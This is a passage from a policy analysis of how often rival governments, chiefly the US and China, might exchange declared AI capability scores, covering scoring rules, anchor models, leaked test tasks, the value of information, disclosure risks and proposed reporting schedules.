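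A rule that also penalises excess width is better than one that only counts how often the next score exceeded the upper figure, which would reward a state that always declared an enormous margin. Suppose the two governments agree that the next score should stay within the upper figure nine times in ten. They could give one penalty point for each point by which the score falls below the upper figure and nine for each point by which it exceeds it. If the rival declared an upper figure of 61 and its next score was 55, the penalty would be 6. With an upper figure of 52 it would have been 27, and with 90 it would have been 35. A state that wants the lowest total over many reports does best by declaring the figure it believes its next score has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

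The official can also learn from the misses. If a rival's margins were high enough nine times in ten, it would have only about a 4% chance of three or more misses in eight quarterly reports, so three misses would suggest that it was careless or was understating its margins. This assumes that misses are independent. A breakthrough that spread quickly could make every state miss at once, so she should compare the rival's record with other states' before accusing it.

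The governments would first have to convert both scores to one scale. Otherwise, a correction that made the test easier could make a forecast look wrong, which is another reason to run the anchor in every round.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can forecast capabilities reliably. Developers hope to see weaker versions of a dangerous skill first, but the full skill may follow before the next test, or the weaker versions may never appear. Setting a margin requires less, because the state only has to estimate its next score on an agreed test. That estimate could still be badly wrong, and past accuracy is little protection if the first large error is the one that matters.

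The rival also supplies the score used to check its forecast. It could hide a jump in capability by declaring a low upper figure in January and then a low score in April. The official could detect this only if the stronger model went on sale and she tested it herself.

### Retired models and leaked tasks

Retesting requires models that are still available and can still be run. In its January revision, METR had to skip some models that were no longer public. It had tested two others, GPT-4-32k and o1-preview, on the new tasks with its old software before they became unavailable. Retesting three early models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have required significant changes to the scaffold.

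Keeping the weights would spare a state most of this trouble, and it costs little. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Keeping the software working is harder, since it may depend on chips and programs that the developer has replaced. Each stored copy also adds to the risk of theft. A requirement to keep each declared model for about two years would limit both problems and allow time for several retests.

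Leaks are a more serious objection, because every round shows the tasks to more people. Leaked tasks could contaminate the training data of later models or reach engineers, who could build scaffolds that suit them unusually well. Letting both governments run the anchor model increases this risk, since both would then hold the tasks. They could limit the damage by running the shared comparison only on tasks they are about to retire.

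Replacing some of the tasks in every round is the usual remedy, and anchor models make it practical because they put the new tasks on the old scale. Anchor models can also help detect a leak. An anchor that finished training before anyone wrote the tasks can't have memorised them, so it should score about the same on reused and fresh tasks of equal difficulty. Suppose the anchor scores 45 on both halves of a test, while the rival's newest model scores 80 on the reused half and 65 on the fresh half. If the 15-point gap is too large to be chance, it is probably due to a leak, and the rival should declare 65.

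## Whether more frequent reporting helps a rival government

The calculations so far have treated a smaller error in a declared score as a gain. A smaller error helps a government only if the government would do something different because of it. The case for frequent reports therefore depends on four premises:

1. The government that receives a score acts on it.
2. An old score leads it to a worse decision.
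3. A newer score would change that decision.
4. The gain from the better decision exceeds the cost of the extra report.

All four probably hold for a few kinds of decision, most of them in cyber defence and crisis diplomacy.

### Whether governments act on scores

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, "Numbers are useful, but they don't drive decisions." She points out that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, but people in Washington still described China as catching up, or even winning. When she asked how large a lead would be large enough, nobody gave her a clear answer.

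Ministers can also choose among differing published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI, and a monthly score from the rival would give them one more. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models, put China's best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a range of 3 to 12 months, according to the translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI found the gap widening, while a private index showed it holding steady.

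Governments do react to news that is sudden or that demonstrates a particular danger. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call this the turning point in restarting the US-China talks. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Silicon Valley was shocked at how close it came to American models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. The official's minister would probably respond faster to a report that the rival's model can now break into a company network unaided than to a report that its score rose from 47 to 52.

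### What a report is worth

Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves a decision. Zhang and Esposito apply this to the firm whose interview agent they studied. Write a for the action the firm takes, θ for the agent's true quality, r for the result of an evaluation and L for the loss. The evaluation is worth

V = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − Eᵣ[minₐ E[L(a, θ) | r]]

The part before the minus sign is the loss the firm expects if it acts without the result, and the part after it is the loss it expects if it sees the result first. If the same action is best whatever the result, the two are equal and V is zero, no matter how often the firm tests. This is the case for a firm that can't repair its agent or has decided on its repairs in advance. V is also zero if repairs are free and the firm has the capacity to make all of them, because it would then make them all without testing.

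Information is worth more to a firm that can fix some of its problems than to one that can fix all or none of them. If it can fix only one of two faults, knowing which is worse lets it avoid the extra damage from fixing the wrong one. Similarly, if a ministry has one team of security specialists that can protect either the power grid or the banks, a report on which of the rival's skills has grown would help it choose.

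Suppose the official's ministry can order power companies to fix their security holes at a cost of $10 million, and that this prevents $50 million of damage if the rival's AI can already break into their systems. The order is worth the cost if she thinks the chance that the AI can do so is above 20%. The table compares her expected loss with and without an accurate report.

| Her estimate of the chance | Expected loss without a report | Expected loss with a report | Value of the report |
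|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | $0.4 million |
| 15% | $7.5 million | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| 95% | $10 million | $9.5 million | $0.5 million |

A report is most useful to a leader who is close to changing her mind, which is another reason to shorten the reporting interval only as a rival nears a dangerous threshold. The figures assume that the report is honest and arrives while an order from her can still help.

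An old score also does less damage if the official corrects for its age. She has already adjusted the January score of 47 to between 57 and 67 for June, assuming that the rival kept pace with the general trend. A new score of 60 would not change her advice. It would have to be something like 80 to do that, so most of the value of frequent reports comes from the few that contain a surprise.

### Decisions that take days and decisions that take years

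The CNAS report translated by Huxiu recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model release. The US government can restrict exports as quickly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June 2026, and three days later the government ordered it to restrict foreign access. Neither case would require a foreign declaration, because the models are already on sale or belong to an American company. A foreign declaration would help if it covered an unreleased model, because defenders could then start fixing vulnerabilities before anyone used the model against them.

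Other decisions take years. In 2012, a committee of the US House of Representatives warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE posed a direct threat to American networks. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and years later Congress had to pay to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) uses this history as a warning about Chinese AI models. A more recent report on Huawei would have changed nothing, because Washington had the information in 2012 and was slow to act.

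Force planning is slower still, since a navy may keep a ship for 30 years. Planners need the trend, and yearly scores would show it almost as well as monthly ones, because two months of progress on Epoch AI's index is about 2.3 points, less than the error in a single model's score. Limits on chip exports are similar. A government can announce them overnight, but they mainly affect the models a rival can train in later years.

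### What frequent reports cost

Expense is probably the smallest drawback of more frequent reporting. Twelve rounds of tests a year would cost about $3 million per model at the prices assumed earlier.

Disclosure matters more. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for the cyber skills of American models, out of concern that published thresholds could reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive operations, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A rival would learn something about those operations from the scores, and frequent scores would also show it when capabilities improved. Yearly reports leave the date of a breakthrough uncertain by a year, but with monthly reports the rival's intelligence service can compare the date with company announcements, hiring and chip deliveries, and work out which laboratory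 to target.

More frequent comparisons also produce more false alarms. Suppose a state's best model does not change for a year, and its testers measure it afresh for each report with an error of 3 points either way. If the other government treats any rise of 5 points since the last report as alarming, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 10% with quarterly reports and more than 25% with monthly reports. Xiao warns that when trust is low, a government may read a technical failure on the other side as a hostile act. A false jump in a declared score could have the same effect. Comparing each score with the average of several earlier ones would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay real ones, which the extra reports were meant to speed up.

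A visible gap between rivals may speed up their race or slow it down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. On that view, a credible report that China is far behind would make it easier for Washington to slow down, and a report that China is close would make it harder. Qian doubts that a report of a large lead would make slowing down easier, because Washington already has a lead and is still not comfortable with slowing down. If she is right, extra reports would on balance speed up the race, because Washington would still be alarmed by bad scores but would change little in response to reassuring ones.

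### When openness reassures and when it alarms

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states can reassure each other more easily when offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. A fort near a border, for example, doesn't threaten the neighboring state. AI scores mostly don't separate offense from defense, because a model that finds software flaws can help to fix them or to exploit them. A rival might find a low cyber score reassuring, but it couldn't tell from a high one how the state would use the skill.

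Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a deal needs enough openness for each side to see that the other is complying, but that the same openness can expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. States reach agreements only when some level of openness provides enough assurance without too much exposure. More frequent reporting increases both, so there may be a best frequency, and for some tests no frequency may be acceptable. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied past crises in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999) and concluded that openness often made them worse. Observers with too much information tended to notice hostile signals and signals that confirmed what they already believed.

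The "missile gap" of the early 1960s supports both sides of the argument. Many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles until satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a few, which calmed Washington. That October, a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly how far ahead the United States was. Some historians count the exposure of Moscow's weakness among Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year. If China trails in AI, regular reports might likewise reassure Washington but put pressure on Beijing, particularly if American officials quoted them in speeches.

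The best argument for frequent reporting is that governments tend to overestimate a rival when they lack information. The United States overestimated the Soviet missile force for years and built some of its own missiles in response. An honestly declared low score might prevent that, but a yearly score could do so too if nothing dramatic happened between reports.

### What the other side can measure for itself

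A government does not need a declaration to learn about a model it can download or buy. The table shows how soon after release CAISI published its results on three Chinese models in 2026, the last of them jointly with Britain's AISI.

| Model | Released | Results published | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 1 May | 7 | Nine benchmarks in five fields |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 17 July | 31 | A full assessment, finished on 8 July |
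| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 23 July | 7 | One benchmark and one simulated attack |

DeepSeek's release date comes from International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* (2026), and the figures for GLM-5.2 from CAISI (2026). Seven days is much shorter than the average of 53 days that a change would take to reach the other government with quarterly tests and delivery in a week.

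UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was less precise because it was done quickly. It appeared before Moonshot had published the model's weights, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber skill from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than other models'. The assessment still clearly showed that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while they completed 28.5. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of break-in on the benchmark, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Once the weights are public, a foreign tester can also rerun the model whenever a better scaffold appears, and so keep that model's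 score up to date without the declaring state's help.

Direct tests also show that a model's score depends on which tests are chosen, a problem that frequent reporting can't solve. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them private, found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The six-month difference came mostly from the choice of tests, and DeepSeek had reason to choose flattering ones because it had customers to impress. Switching from quarterly to monthly reports would reduce the maximum age of a score by only two months. Two governments would gain more from first agreeing on the tests than from reporting more often.

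Beijing can learn less about American models by testing them than Washington can learn about Chinese ones. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, almost all Chinese models are open source, while Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and the US government restricts the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users. Even when a Chinese tester can buy access to an American model, its safeguards may refuse dangerous requests. CAISI tested the American models with these safeguards switched off, so a foreign buyer would probably underestimate what the model can do. Beijing would therefore learn more from American declarations than Washington would from Chinese ones, which gives Washington little reason to want frequent reporting.

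China's commerce ministry has proposed that developers of frontier models get government approval before sharing them abroad, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Brand and Lambert think people overreacted to the proposal, since open-source technology would get approval automatically. If Beijing ever withheld that approval, CAISI would lose its main source of information about Chinese models.

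Declarations give the other government the most new information about unreleased models, such as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it cannot test them itself. For the same reason, it would have to take the declared scores on trust. States are also least willing to discuss these models.

### Proposals for a schedule

American and Chinese analysts mostly agree on regular contact, but they propose meetings rather than reporting scores on set dates. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to regularly update each other on how they test models and reduce risks, and perhaps to promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happens. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group and, to begin with, named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial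 Intelligence Governance*, would also bring more scientists into unofficial talks, which can continue when official ones stop.

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from AI, narrowly at first, and to set up a hotline and a working group that announces the date of its next meeting. The idea of separating real threats from ordinary competition came from a Chinese state television post. MacCarthy and Schonander, by contrast, would leave red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. An agreed definition would help with reporting even if the governments set no limit based on it, because a government could then ignore small changes in a score, which would otherwise be open to interpretation, and ask about the few scores that came near the threshold.

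Keeping to a schedule may be harder than agreeing on one. The two governments held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold another round until September 2026. If they had agreed in Geneva to report quarterly and the arrangement had lapsed with the talks, they would have missed about nine reports. Asia Society blames an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can test models are not the people with the power to make decisions. CAISI relies on voluntary arrangements with developers. The White House forced out CAISI's new director four days into the job in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network of institutes that does not itself test models, although some of its members do.

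China has people who can do these assessments. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, independently assessed the DeepSeek V4 Pro version released on 13 August. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI but gave itself no power to overrule it. Concordia AI published the assessment, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), on 26 November, 105 days after the release. A team working at that pace could not keep up with quarterly reports, though it might manage half-yearly ones.

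A missed report can look like concealment, so two governments would do better to start with an interval they can keep. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for routine contact. The governments could begin with half-yearly scores for models already on sale. Each could check the other's scores by testing the models itself, so the reports would reveal little. Both would also learn whether their testers can meet a deadline before they rely on scores that nobody abroad can verify.
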